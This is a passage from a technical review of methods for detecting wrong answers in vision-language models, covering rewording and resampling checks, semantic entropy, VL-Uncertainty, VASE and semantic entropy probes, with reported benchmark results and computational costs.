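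A model can also use the image but misread it in the same way every time. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, describe such a mistake as a function e that turns the right answer a into e(a). Rewording the question doesn't change a. If e doesn't depend on the wording either, the model gives e(a) every time, so rewording can't reveal the error. For example, a model that adds 10 to every value in a chart reads 40 as 50 however the user words the question.

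Khanbayov and Kurban took ten wrong answers that had stayed the same when they changed a chart's style, then reworded the questions. Rewording flagged none of them, though the sample was small and selected for stability. They propose changing the chart's data so that the right answer changes by a known amount. For example, a model might read a value of 40 as 50. If every value in the chart is then doubled and the model reads 80 as 90, the error is exposed, because doubling its first answer would give 100. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such edits flagged 54% of 97 stable wrong answers, along with 14% of right ones. The method requires the data behind a chart, which a photograph doesn't have.

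### Comparisons with resampling, and the costs

Sampling a new answer to the same question is simpler than rewording the question. In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) compared the two approaches using ten answers per question. They counted how often each approach led to trusting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| Model and method | Dyn-VQA | Visual7W | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
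| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, resampling | 0.545 | 0.570 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rewording | 0.803 | 0.566 | 0.536 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, resampling | 0.898 | 0.708 | 0.671 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, rewording | 0.898 | 0.692 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-16B, resampling | 0.803 | 0.646 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-16B, rewording | 0.808 | 0.626 | 0.576 |

Rewording made a large difference in one of nine cases, Qwen2.5-VL on Dyn-VQA, a set of questions that often require outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Ding and colleagues explain that this model tends to repeat its wrong answer when resampled, whereas the other two models already vary theirs. But Qwen2.5-VL gets only about 18% of Dyn-VQA questions right, so a system that rejected every answer would score about 0.82, and rewording raised the score only to about that level.

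In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) reimplemented neighbourhood consistency for LLaVA-1.5-13B, again using BLIP to generate the questions. They compared it with semantic entropy, which used 50 sampled answers per question, and reported AUROC in percent.

| Dataset | Neighbourhood consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 75.1 | 83.5 |
| OK-VQA | 52.8 | 70.9 |
| AdVQA | 64.8 | 75.9 |
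| MathVista | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 68.6 | 75.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 77.3 |

Semantic entropy did better than neighbourhood consistency on every dataset, and neighbourhood consistency was close to chance on OK-VQA, where Khan and Fu had found a clear benefit. Their result may differ because they combined agreement with confidence and restricted the model to a list of answers.

For each question, neighbourhood consistency requires k extra calls to the tested model and k short runs of the generator. With k = 5, checking the 10,000 AdVQA questions takes 50,000 extra calls. The generator also needs labelled data, and VQA v2 has about 440,000 training examples, each with an image, a question and an answer. Those labels don't depend on the model under test, so the same generator can check any model without anyone marking that model's answers as right or wrong. But someone who wants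 to keep errors below a set limit needs marked answers to decide how many agreements to require.

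## What happens when both the image and the question are perturbed?

VL-Uncertainty, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewords the question and blurs the image. It gives the vision-language model five altered versions of the same image and question, and flags the original answer if the five free-form replies differ too much in meaning, as measured by semantic entropy. The method doesn't need labelled answers for training or access to the model's internals.

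### Semantic entropy

The best-known version of this measure comes from research on text models by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main tests, and group those that entail each other. The semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's token probabilities are available, p(c) comes from the total probability of the answers in the group. Otherwise it is the group's share of the sampled answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version works about as well.

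Across 30 combinations of text model and question set, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states.

Grouping answers by meaning can still go wrong. When asked for the launch date of a British television service, one model replied "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The entailment check put the two versions in separate groups because the year alone does not entail the full date, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

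### How VL-Uncertainty works

1. The model answers the original question about the original image at a temperature of 0.1, which gives something close to its most likely answer. This is the answer to be checked.
2. The system makes five copies of the image with increasing Gaussian blur, using radii of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 pixels.
3. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, rewords the question five times at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5. Higher temperatures tend to give freer rewordings.
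4. The system pairs the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest of each.
5. The vision-language model answers each pair, at a higher temperature than in step 1.
6. Qwen2.5-3B groups the five replies by two-way entailment.
7. The system computes the entropy of the groups and flags the original answer if it is above 1.

Zhang and colleagues chose blur by analogy with a short-sighted person. Someone who recognises an object equally well with and without glasses is probably sure what it is. They argue that resampling alone often returns the same wrong answer, and that changing the input is more likely to reveal the model's uncertainty.

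Suppose the question is "What is the man holding?" and the five replies are "an umbrella", "umbrella", "He is holding an umbrella", "a walking stick" and "a rolled-up newspaper". The groups have three, one and one members, so

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46 = 1.37,

and the system flags the original answer.

Because the threshold is fixed, the base of the logarithm matters. The published formula doesn't specify the base, but a demonstration in the code that Zhang and colleagues released indicates that it is 2. In the demonstration, a model misidentifies a picture from *Titanic* as one from *Coco*, and the program prints an uncertainty of 2.32. This is log₂ 5, the entropy of five replies with five different meanings.

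| Sizes of the groups | Entropy, base 2 | Entropy, natural logarithm | Flagged by the released code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 4 + 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | no |
| 3 + 2 | 0.97 | 0.67 | no |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 1.37 | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 1.52 | 1.05 | yes |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.92 | 1.33 | yes |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 2.32 | 1.61 | yes |

With base-2 logarithms, the threshold flags an answer when the five replies have at least three different meanings. With natural logarithms, it would not flag the umbrella example.

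Five replies to a question with only two possible answers can't form three groups, so under this rule VL-Uncertainty can't flag a yes-or-no answer unless the model says something other than "yes" or "no". The entropy calculation also leaves out the original answer. If the model first says "a wallet" and then says "an umbrella" five times, the entropy is zero and "a wallet" isn't flagged.

### Ten models, four benchmarks

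Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 families, all since superseded. They used open questions from MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench and multiple-choice questions from MMMU (college level) and ScienceQA (school level). For comparison, they applied ordinary semantic entropy to repeated answers to the original question and image. The table gives detection accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten models.

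| Benchmark | Questions | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Smallest and largest gain for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 218 | 65.3 | 71.8 | 0.9 and 11.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 60 | 62.3 | 72.0 | 3.3 and 20.0 |
| MMMU | 825 | 53.6 | 57.9 | 0.2 and 6.7 |
| ScienceQA | 2,017 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 0.3 and 13.9 |

VL-Uncertainty scored higher than semantic entropy in all 40 comparisons, but the margin varied widely. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, it scored 82.11% against 72.48%, a gain of 21 questions. With InternVL2-8B on MMMU, it scored 55.15% against 54.91%, a gain of two questions out of 825. On ScienceQA, nine of the ten models gained 2.2 points or less. Many ScienceQA questions have only two options, and VL-Uncertainty can hardly ever flag answers to these.

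These accuracies are hard to interpret without each model's error rate, which is also the accuracy a detector would get by flagging every answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report the error rates, but their results for another baseline, GAVIE, suggest they may be high. GAVIE uses a second vision-language model to score each answer, and its accuracy averaged only 34% on MM-Vet and 30% on LLaVA-Bench. Reversing all its verdicts would give 66% and 70%, better than semantic entropy on both benchmarks. On LLaVA-Bench, the reversed verdicts would also beat VL-Uncertainty for five of the ten models. The most likely reason for GAVIE's low scores is that it accepted nearly every answer and most answers were wrong. If so, flagging every answer would do about as well as the reversed verdicts.

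The fixed threshold may also favour VL-Uncertainty. Changing the input tends to make replies more varied, which pushes more answers over the threshold. If a model is usually wrong, flagging more of its answers raises detection accuracy even if the scores are no better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

AUROC avoids this problem. *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, reports it for a very similar method. With an InternVL model, the method's AUROC was 63.5 on MM-Vet, compared with 60.6 for semantic entropy, and 68.0 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 65.8. With GPT-4o on MM-Vet, it was 56.1, compared with 52.8. These gains are much smaller than most of the gains in accuracy. In tests on newer models in *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), VL-Uncertainty sometimes did worse than semantic entropy.

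### Is it keeping the meaning that helps?

Zhang and colleagues attribute VL-Uncertainty's success to perturbations that keep the meaning of the input. If a change alters the right answer, a reliable model's replies should change too, so disagreement no longer indicates uncertainty. They tested this by replacing parts of the method, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 218 MM-Vet questions each time.

The next table compares changes to the image. Its figure for blur is the same as the full method's, so each test apparently included the reworded questions too.

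| Change to the image | Do Zhang and colleagues say it keeps the meaning? | Detection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | yes | 82.11 |
| Sharpening | yes | 74.31 |
| Random noise | yes | 73.85 |
| Turning random pixels black | yes | 73.85 |
| Brightness | yes | 72.94 |
| Black and white specks | yes | 72.02 |
| Contrast | yes | 71.56 |
| Shifting | no | 72.02 |
| Flipping | no | 71.56 |
| Rotation | no | 70.18 |
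| Cropping | no | 67.43 |
| Erasing a square | no | 64.68 |
| None (question reworded only) | – | 74.31 |

Cropping and erasing gave the lowest scores, as the explanation predicts, because they can remove what the question is about. But the explanation doesn't account for why blur did so well. None of the other six changes that keep the meaning did better than leaving the image alone. Changing the contrast scored the same as flipping the image and caught only three more questions than rotating it by up to 40 degrees. On average, the six scored 73.1%, which is 3.9 points higher than the 69.2% for the changes that Zhang and colleagues say alter the meaning. The gap between blur and the next-best change is twice that difference.

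The tests on questions follow a similar pattern. With blurred images and the original question, accuracy was 77.06%. Deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping words lowered it to between 67.43% and 74.77%. Telling a language model simply to rephrase the question lowered it to 72.48%. More detailed instructions gave accuracies from 75.23% to 82.11%, with the highest from an instruction that asked for a "semantic-equivalent" variation.

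The size of the rewording model had a surprising effect.

| Qwen2.5 model | Detection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.92 |
| 1.5 billion | 69.27 |
| 3 billion | 82.11 |
| 7 billion | 73.39 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models fail to keep the meaning of complex questions and that the largest adds unnecessary details. However, a 7-billion-parameter model should follow an instruction to keep the meaning at least as well as a 3-billion-parameter one. Qwen2.5 also groups the replies and marks the original answers to open questions as right or wrong. If the test changed the model in those roles too, some of the differences may come from poor grouping or marking.

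Even the order of pairing appeared to matter. When the same five blur levels and five rewordings were paired differently, accuracy fell to between 72.94% and 75.69%. Zhang and colleagues argue that pairing easy with easy and hard with hard gives the model a range of difficulty, so an uncertain model gets some versions right and others wrong. That may be true, but it is a different explanation from saying the method works because the perturbations preserve meaning, since the order of pairing doesn't affect meaning.

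Chance may also help explain why the chosen settings stand out. Zhang and colleagues compared their final method with about 45 alternatives on the same 218 questions, and it scored 9 points above the average alternative. If 46 equally good settings had independent results on 218 questions, the best would beat their true accuracy by about 6 points through luck alone. Luck probably accounts for less than that here, because the settings share questions and original answers.

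This kind of selection affects the results for the other nine models less. They gained an average of 6.1 points on MM-Vet, so the improvement is not limited to the model used to choose the settings. However, they answered the same questions as that model, and the problems with the fixed threshold still apply.

### Video, audio and 3D objects

*Uncertainty-o* extends the approach to other kinds of input. It changes a video's speed, a recording's volume or the density of a 3D point cloud, a set of points that represents an object. It pairs these changes with reworded questions, again from mild to strong, and computes the entropy of five replies. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three datasets for each kind of input.

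| Input | Model | Semantic entropy | *Uncertainty-o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | InternVL | 62.2 | 65.7 |
| Video | VideoLLaMA | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Audio | OneLLM | 56.6 | 67.5 |
| 3D point clouds | PointLLM | 52.5 | 61.3 |

The method beat semantic entropy on all twelve datasets. The largest gain was for descriptions of sound recordings in ClothoV2, where it scored 77.7 and semantic entropy scored 62.1. But on two of the three video datasets it scored only 55.4 and 52.4, little better than guessing.

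Zhang and colleagues also compared 24 perturbations of video, audio and point clouds. Those that kept the meaning did better on average, which supports their explanation more broadly than the image tests do. For example, changing a video's speed worked better than cropping its frames. But whether a change keeps the meaning depends on the question, so speeding up a video would be a poor test for a question about how fast a car is moving.

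On one video dataset, MSRVTT-QA, changing only the questions raised AUROC from 51.6 to 53.0, changing only the video raised it to 54.1, and changing both raised it to 55.4. But pairing the same changes at random gave 51.1, slightly worse than making no changes. The improvement therefore needs to be confirmed on other data.

### Does the image or the wording drive the replies?

When the image and the question both change, it is unclear which change made the replies disagree. Huy and colleagues separated the two effects by combining every reworded question with every altered image and grouping the replies by meaning. For each group, they measured the largest share of replies that came from a single rewording (text purity) and the largest share from a single altered image (image purity). If a group contains eight replies, six of them to the same rewording, its text purity is 75%.

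The questions came from ViLP, whose images either match or contradict expectations. Higher text purity means the groups correspond more closely to the wording than to the image.

| Model | Text purity (%) | Image purity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.3 | 38.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.1 | 43.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 47.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 37.4 | 34.6 |

For all four models, rewording the question mattered more than altering the image. Huy and colleagues conclude that a score based on both changes mainly reflects sensitivity to wording, even when the uncertainty comes from the picture. A separate model that represents images and text as vectors also placed the reworded questions four to five times as far from the original input as the altered images.

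This difference depends partly on how strong the changes were. Huy and colleagues used mild random noise, and a stronger distortion would presumably have changed the replies more. VL-Uncertainty's own tests also suggest the opposite, with blur alone reaching 77.06% and rewording alone 74.31%, although that is a difference of only six questions.

Their alternative, visual semantic entropy, adds noise to the image but leaves the question unchanged. It samples ten answers, groups them, and picks one representative from each group. The score is the average difference in meaning between two representatives drawn at random, with those from larger groups more likely to be drawn.

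Adding noise to the image also improved ordinary semantic entropy, without any rewording of the question. On AOKVQA, a set of questions that need general knowledge as well as the image, AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.732 to 0.775 for Gemma 3, and from 0.747 to 0.788 for Qwen3-VL.

It is less clear whether adding noise to the image helps by testing what the model sees. Huy and colleagues located the objects named in each question and answer, then added noise only inside or only outside them. With Qwen2.5-VL, their score had an AUROC of 0.711 without noise, 0.752 with noise outside the objects, 0.791 with noise inside them and 0.783 with noise everywhere. Noise outside the objects gave more than half of the improvement from noise everywhere. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model in general, although the background can also matter to a question.

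### When does blur hide the answer?

VL-Uncertainty's blur is light, with a maximum radius of 1.4. When Zhang and colleagues used a range of 0.5 to 2.5, the widest they tried, accuracy fell from 82.11% to 76.15%. They suggest that large steps between blur levels inflate the uncertainty scores. However, accuracy was even lower, at 74.31%, with a narrower and milder range of 0.6 to 1.0, so these tests don't show a clear limit on blur strength.

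Li and colleagues went far beyond that range, blurring images with a radius of 10. They tested average token probability, their trained probe and the entailment-based consistency check, and all three detectors became significantly less effective. The labels still referred to the clear images, so the blur had evidently removed details that the models needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it can't count as a meaning-preserving perturbation.

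No single blur radius can be the limit for every picture and question. A slight blur won't stop anyone from recognising a large dog, but it can make small print unreadable. The limit also depends on the size of the photograph, because LLaVA-1.5 resizes images to 336 pixels across. A 1.4-pixel blur on a photograph 1,344 pixels wide shrinks to about 0.35 pixels before the model processes it, but the same blur would have a much larger effect on a small image.

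In medical images, the detail that determines the answer can be very faint. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* that a weak change to the image keeps the diagnosis visible, but the model may ignore the change and rely on its language prior, while a strong change can hide the evidence a doctor needs. In their published reply to peer reviewers, they count VL-Uncertainty's blur as strong and say it could obscure signs of a collapsed lung. One reviewer objected that they had not tested this claim on model predictions or with human readers.

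### Amplifying the effect of the image

Liao and colleagues' solution, VASE, compares the model's answers to a usable image with its answers to a degraded one:

1. The model gives ten answers about mildly altered versions of the image. The alterations include rotation by up to 10 degrees, cropping of up to 10% and small changes in brightness.
2. It also answers the question about a copy with added noise that hides fine detail.
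3. An entailment model groups the answers and matches the groups between the two sets. This gives each meaning a probability P for the usable image and P′ for the noisy one.
4. The system computes 2P − P′ for each meaning and applies the softmax function, which converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. The VASE score is the entropy of these new probabilities.

Suppose a model says "pneumonia" in 90% of its answers about an X-ray and "normal" in the other 10%. Ordinary semantic entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.33 regardless of how the model answers about a noisy copy of the X-ray, whereas VASE depends on both sets of answers.

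| Answers to the noisy image | 2P − P′ | After softmax | VASE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% pneumonia, 50% normal | 1.3 and −0.3 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 90% pneumonia, 10% normal | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.62 |

In the second case, the noise doesn't change the answers, which suggests that they don't depend on the image, and the score is higher. But a model can also give the same answers because it still recognises the pneumonia through the noise. A senior reviewer of the original paper raised a similar objection, that stable answers don't prove reliance on language.

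In a follow-up, *UniVRSE*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same calculation to four sets of medical questions and three medical models. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

| Question set | Questions | Semantic entropy | VASE calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 200 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray) | 645 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Path-VQA (pathology) | 3,357 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
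| MIMIC-Diff-VQA (chest X-rays) | 7,908 | 55.7 | 57.0 |

It beat semantic entropy in 11 of 12 combinations, by an average of 1.9 points overall. The largest gain, from 71.87 to 76.25, was for MedGemma-4B on VQA-RAD. Liao and colleagues also compared four noise levels on that combination and found their default to be the best, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

Their tests on the same combination support one half of the dilemma. For this medical model, mild changes to the image alone raised AUROC only from 71.87 to 71.94, whereas mild noise had clearly helped general-purpose models on AOKVQA. The comparison with a noisy copy raised the medical model's AUROC to 74.37 without the mild changes and to 76.25 with them.

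Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), a separate group, tested VASE on radiology and endoscopy questions in *HEDGE*, comparing it with semantic entropy and with RadFlag, which counts how many sampled answers differ in meaning from the original. VASE gave the most robust results overall, particularly when they grouped answers by sentence-vector similarity rather than by entailment. However, they tuned the similarity threshold to maximise AUROC, which requires labelled answers. Detection worked best with Qwen2.5-VL and worst with MedGemma, and answers given as short labels were easier to group than full sentences.

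### Errors that stay the same

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. For example, a text model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. They say the method doesn't help with errors that a model repeats consistently, perhaps because it learned a common misconception.

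If all the replies mean the same thing, there is one group with a probability of 1, so H = −1 × log 1 = 0, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Grouping the replies more accurately or sampling more of them doesn't change this. The VASE score is also zero if every answer to both the usable and the noisy image has the same meaning, because softmax gives that meaning a probability of 1.

Like rewording, a slight blur may not change an error that comes from the model's language prior, such as calling a green banana "yellow". A stronger blur could make detection worse, because answers that depend on the image would start to vary while those based on the language prior stayed the same. The method would then be more likely to flag the answers that use the image.

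Huy and colleagues looked for such stable errors among Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers to ViLP questions with misleading pictures. They used the logit lens to select the cases where the word probabilities for the image patches were most concentrated. Semantic entropy was low for these wrong answers.

Adding noise to the images raised the average entropy by 0.16. The increase was between 0.08 and 0.09 for Gemma 3 on the same dataset and for both models on another set of misleading pictures. Noise therefore exposed some of these errors, but the average increases were smaller than the effect of a single dissenting reply among ten, which raises entropy from zero to 0.33 (with natural logarithms). VL-Uncertainty requires far more disagreement to reject an answer. If two of its five replies give the same alternative answer, the entropy is 0.97 (with base-2 logarithms) and the original answer still passes.

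## What do repeated sampling and entailment checks cost?

### Counting the calls

Generating an answer of M tokens takes M passes through the model's layers. Sampling N more answers of similar length takes about N × M more passes. Methods that reword the question also need a language model to write N rewordings.

Changing the image adds computation that this count doesn't include. The first pass for any answer processes the whole input, including every image vector. A model that samples ten answers to the same input can run this pass once and reuse the result, but it has to run the pass again for each blurred copy of the image. When the answer is a single word, the first pass is most of the computation.

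The next step is to group the answers by meaning. N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs an entailment judgement in both directions, so grouping can take up to N(N − 1) judgements. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual shortcut, which compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. The answer joins a group if the two entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none.

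| Answers sampled | Judgements for every pair | With the shortcut, if all answers agree | With the shortcut, if all answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| 20 | 380 | 38 | 380 |

The shortcut therefore saves the most when the model's answers are consistent. A program can also skip the second direction of an entailment check whenever the first fails, which saves up to half the judgements when all the answers differ.

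The order of the answers can affect the groups as well as the amount of computation. Grouping assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, classes this as the strongest assumption about meaning that any of them make. This assumption can fail with real entailment models. Suppose a model matches "couch" with both "sofa" and "settee", but doesn't match "sofa" with "settee". If each new answer is compared only with the first answer in each group, the three answers form one group when "couch" comes first but two when "sofa" does.

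### Measured times

Park and colleagues timed several detectors on ViLP questions using one A100 GPU, and the table gives the seconds per question. Stated confidence means asking the model to rate its answer from 0 to 100. EigenScore samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states vary, so it needs no entailment model.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 1.82 |
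| EigenScore | 5.86 | 8.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 7.05 | 12.4 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 13.6 | 20.2 |

For 10,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B would need about 1.6 hours with stated confidence, 20 hours with semantic entropy and 38 hours with VL-Uncertainty.

SVAR, which reads only the attention weights from a single answer, took 0.39 seconds with LLaVA and 1.59 seconds with Qwen, which is probably close to the time each model takes to answer once. By that measure, semantic entropy took 18 times as long as an ordinary answer with LLaVA and 8 times as long with Qwen. Kossen and colleagues estimate a 5-to-10-fold increase for text models.

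Sampling seems to take more time than comparing the answers. If EigenScore and semantic entropy used the same number of samples, the difference in their running times suggests that grouping the answers took about 1.2 seconds with LLaVA and 3.6 seconds with Qwen. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) timed this step separately on newer GPUs in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*. Computing semantic entropy from 20 finished answers took 0.72 seconds per question on OK-VQA and 1.04 seconds on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

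VL-Uncertainty samples only five answers, so its longer times probably come from its other steps. It processes five different images, and it uses a language model with 3 billion parameters to write the rewordings and judge entailment. Semantic entropy often uses DeBERTa-large, a classifier with about 400 million parameters, to judge entailment.

Repeated sampling and entailment checks also take more compute when answers are longer, which is why Li and colleagues ran no consistency checks on whole passages. However, they had already run these checks on single sentences, and could presumably have averaged the sentence scores for each description without drawing new samples.

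### Answers in the wrong group

Li and colleagues compared four ways of checking a sentence against ten sampled descriptions. On sentences from M-HalDetect, entailment did best, with an average AUC-PR of 49.6 over their five models. BERTScore, which measures the similarity of word vectors, was only about 3 points lower, at 46.7. A score based on word frequencies reached 41.0, and one based on questions about the sentence reached 40.5. Guessing would score 29.3.

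An entailment model returns a probability, which a fixed threshold converts to a yes or no. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which studies when to pass a question to a stronger text model, groups two answers together only if the probability is above 0.5 in both directions, so answers with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45 would go in separate groups.

Hoche and colleagues reproduce three pairs of answers that DeBERTa-large failed to match. In one pair, it put "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" in different groups. In another, one answer gives mammals "hair or fur" and the other gives them only "hair". Separating this second pair is defensible, since having hair or fur does not strictly entail having hair. Some of these splits therefore come from the strictness of two-way entailment, so a more accurate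 model would not remove them.

Questions about images create a further problem, because the entailment models in these methods take only text as input. If a photograph shows two men, "the man on the left" and "the man in the blue shirt" may be the same person. The model can't tell this from the phrases alone, so it is likely to treat them as different answers.

Wrongly splitting answers raises the entropy and can cause a false alarm. If all five replies in VL-Uncertainty mean the same thing but the entailment model puts two of them in separate groups, one reply in each, the entropy rises from 0 to 1.37, above the threshold of 1. Wrongly merging answers lowers the entropy, so if the model treats "two dogs" and "three dogs" as equivalent, the error may go undetected.

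Long answers are much more likely to be split into different groups because they can agree on some claims and differ on others. If two descriptions make five claims each and have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each claim, the chance that they agree on all five is 59%. With ten claims, it is 35%. Even two correct descriptions fail the test if one mentions a lamp and the other a rug. Ten long descriptions can therefore form ten groups, which gives the maximum entropy, whether or not they contain errors.

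Checking one sentence at a time avoids much of this problem. Checking each sentence of a five-sentence description against ten samples takes 50 one-way entailment checks, while comparing every pair of ten samples can take 90. Longer text may also need a better entailment model. Kossen and colleagues used DeBERTa-large for answers of about 15 characters but switched to GPT-3.5 for one-sentence answers of about 100 characters.

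### A score that mostly counts groups

The score can mislead even when answers are grouped correctly. *Not All Inconsistency Is Equal* (Shi, Yue and colleagues, 2026) finds that discrete semantic entropy, which uses each group's share of the samples as that group's probability, depends mainly on the number of groups. It therefore cannot distinguish harmless variation between answers from contradiction.

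With five samples, the first part of this finding follows from arithmetic. An answer with more groups always has higher entropy, however the replies are divided. Two groups give at most 0.97 (with base-2 logarithms), while three give at least 1.37. NumSets, an older method that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes, counts the groups and would therefore produce nearly the same ranking. With ten samples there are exceptions. Three groups of eight, one and one have an entropy of 0.92, compared with 1 for two groups of five.

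Suppose the replies to a question about an animal are "a dog", "a terrier", "a puppy", "a small dog" and "a brown dog". No two of these entail each other in both directions, so they form five groups with an entropy of 2.32, and VL-Uncertainty flags the original answer. If three replies are "a dog" and two are "a cat", the entropy is 0.97 and the answer passes, although this disagreement is more serious.

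Shi and colleagues replace the single score with two. Belief divergence measures how far apart the different views are, and belief conflict measures direct contradiction. They report that this measures uncertainty more reliably. Huy and colleagues also object that semantic entropy ignores how close two groups are in meaning. Their visual semantic entropy accounts for this by representing each group with the answer closest to the rest of the group, then comparing those answers. In the example, the five kinds of dog should be closer together than "a dog" and "a cat".

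### Getting more from fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce computation is to sample fewer answers, but a small sample tends to underestimate the entropy. If a model has ten equally likely answers with different meanings, the true entropy is 3.32 bits, but an estimate from five samples cannot exceed 2.32 bits.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, address this with Bayesian estimation. They keep a belief about how the model's probability is spread over the possible meanings, and update it after each sample. With K possible meanings, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1:

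belief = Dirichlet(α + c₁, …, α + c_K).

Here c₁ to c_K count how many samples had each meaning, and α is a constant that leaves some probability for meanings that have not appeared yet. The estimate is the average entropy under this belief. Suppose there are two possible meanings and α is 1. After two samples that agree, ordinary semantic entropy is 0 and the Bayesian estimate is 0.46 (with natural logarithms). After ten samples that agree, the Bayesian estimate falls to 0.25.

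The method improves this estimate with the model's own probability for each sampled answer, so even a single sample can be useful. If the model gave "a dog" a probability of 0.95, that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.95. With only one other possible meaning, the entropy cannot exceed 0.20.

The number of possible meanings is usually unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training questions to estimate how often each number occurs. They also track the uncertainty of the entropy estimate and stop sampling once the estimate is precise enough, so easy questions get fewer samples than hard ones.

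On average, the method needed 41% fewer samples than ordinary semantic entropy to detect hallucinations equally well. That would cut ten samples to about six, and the maximum number of entailment judgements from 90 to 30. With the number of samples fixed at two per question, its AUROC averaged 0.749 over three models and four datasets, compared with 0.677 for discrete semantic entropy. Discrete semantic entropy needed five samples to reach 0.765.

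The 200 training questions need no correctness labels, but the method needs the probability of each sampled answer, which some companies don't provide. Ciosek and colleagues tested it only on text models. The saving could differ for answers about images, particularly if each sample uses a different version of the image.

### Moving the sampling into training

Semantic entropy probes avoid sampling when the detector is in use. Kossen and colleagues train a linear probe to predict from one hidden state whether the semantic entropy would be high or low:

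1. The model answers a training question, and the system stores a hidden state from one layer. It comes either from the end of the answer or from the last token of the question.
2. The model samples ten more answers at a high temperature, and an entailment model groups them.
3. The system computes the semantic entropy and labels it "high" or "low". It chooses the dividing line that makes the values within each class as similar as possible.
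4. The probe learns to predict this label from the hidden state.

Producing the training labels takes ten sampled answers and up to 90 entailment judgements per question, but nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. For 2,000 training questions, that is 20,000 sampled answers, as many as semantic entropy would need to check 2,000 questions in use. After that, each check requires almost no computation.

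In tests on five text models, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest values came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the probe could do well there just by recognising the type of question. In another test, when they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained with such passages.

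The probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On new datasets, their AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher on average, depending on the model and answer length. They still did worse than sampling ten answers. They also have semantic entropy's main weakness, because a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way has zero entropy and is therefore labeled "low" in training.

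Hoche and colleagues later tested these probes on four vision-language models and six image datasets. The probes' average AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.755 for semantic entropy with 20 samples. The gap was wider on VizWiz, where the probes averaged 0.678 and semantic entropy 0.788. But on the radiology questions in VQA-RAD, the probes averaged 0.805 and semantic entropy 0.697. A probe that only imitated semantic entropy would be unlikely to beat it by so much, so these probes may detect something else that correlates with errors, such as the type of question.

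### Replacing entailment with sentence embeddings

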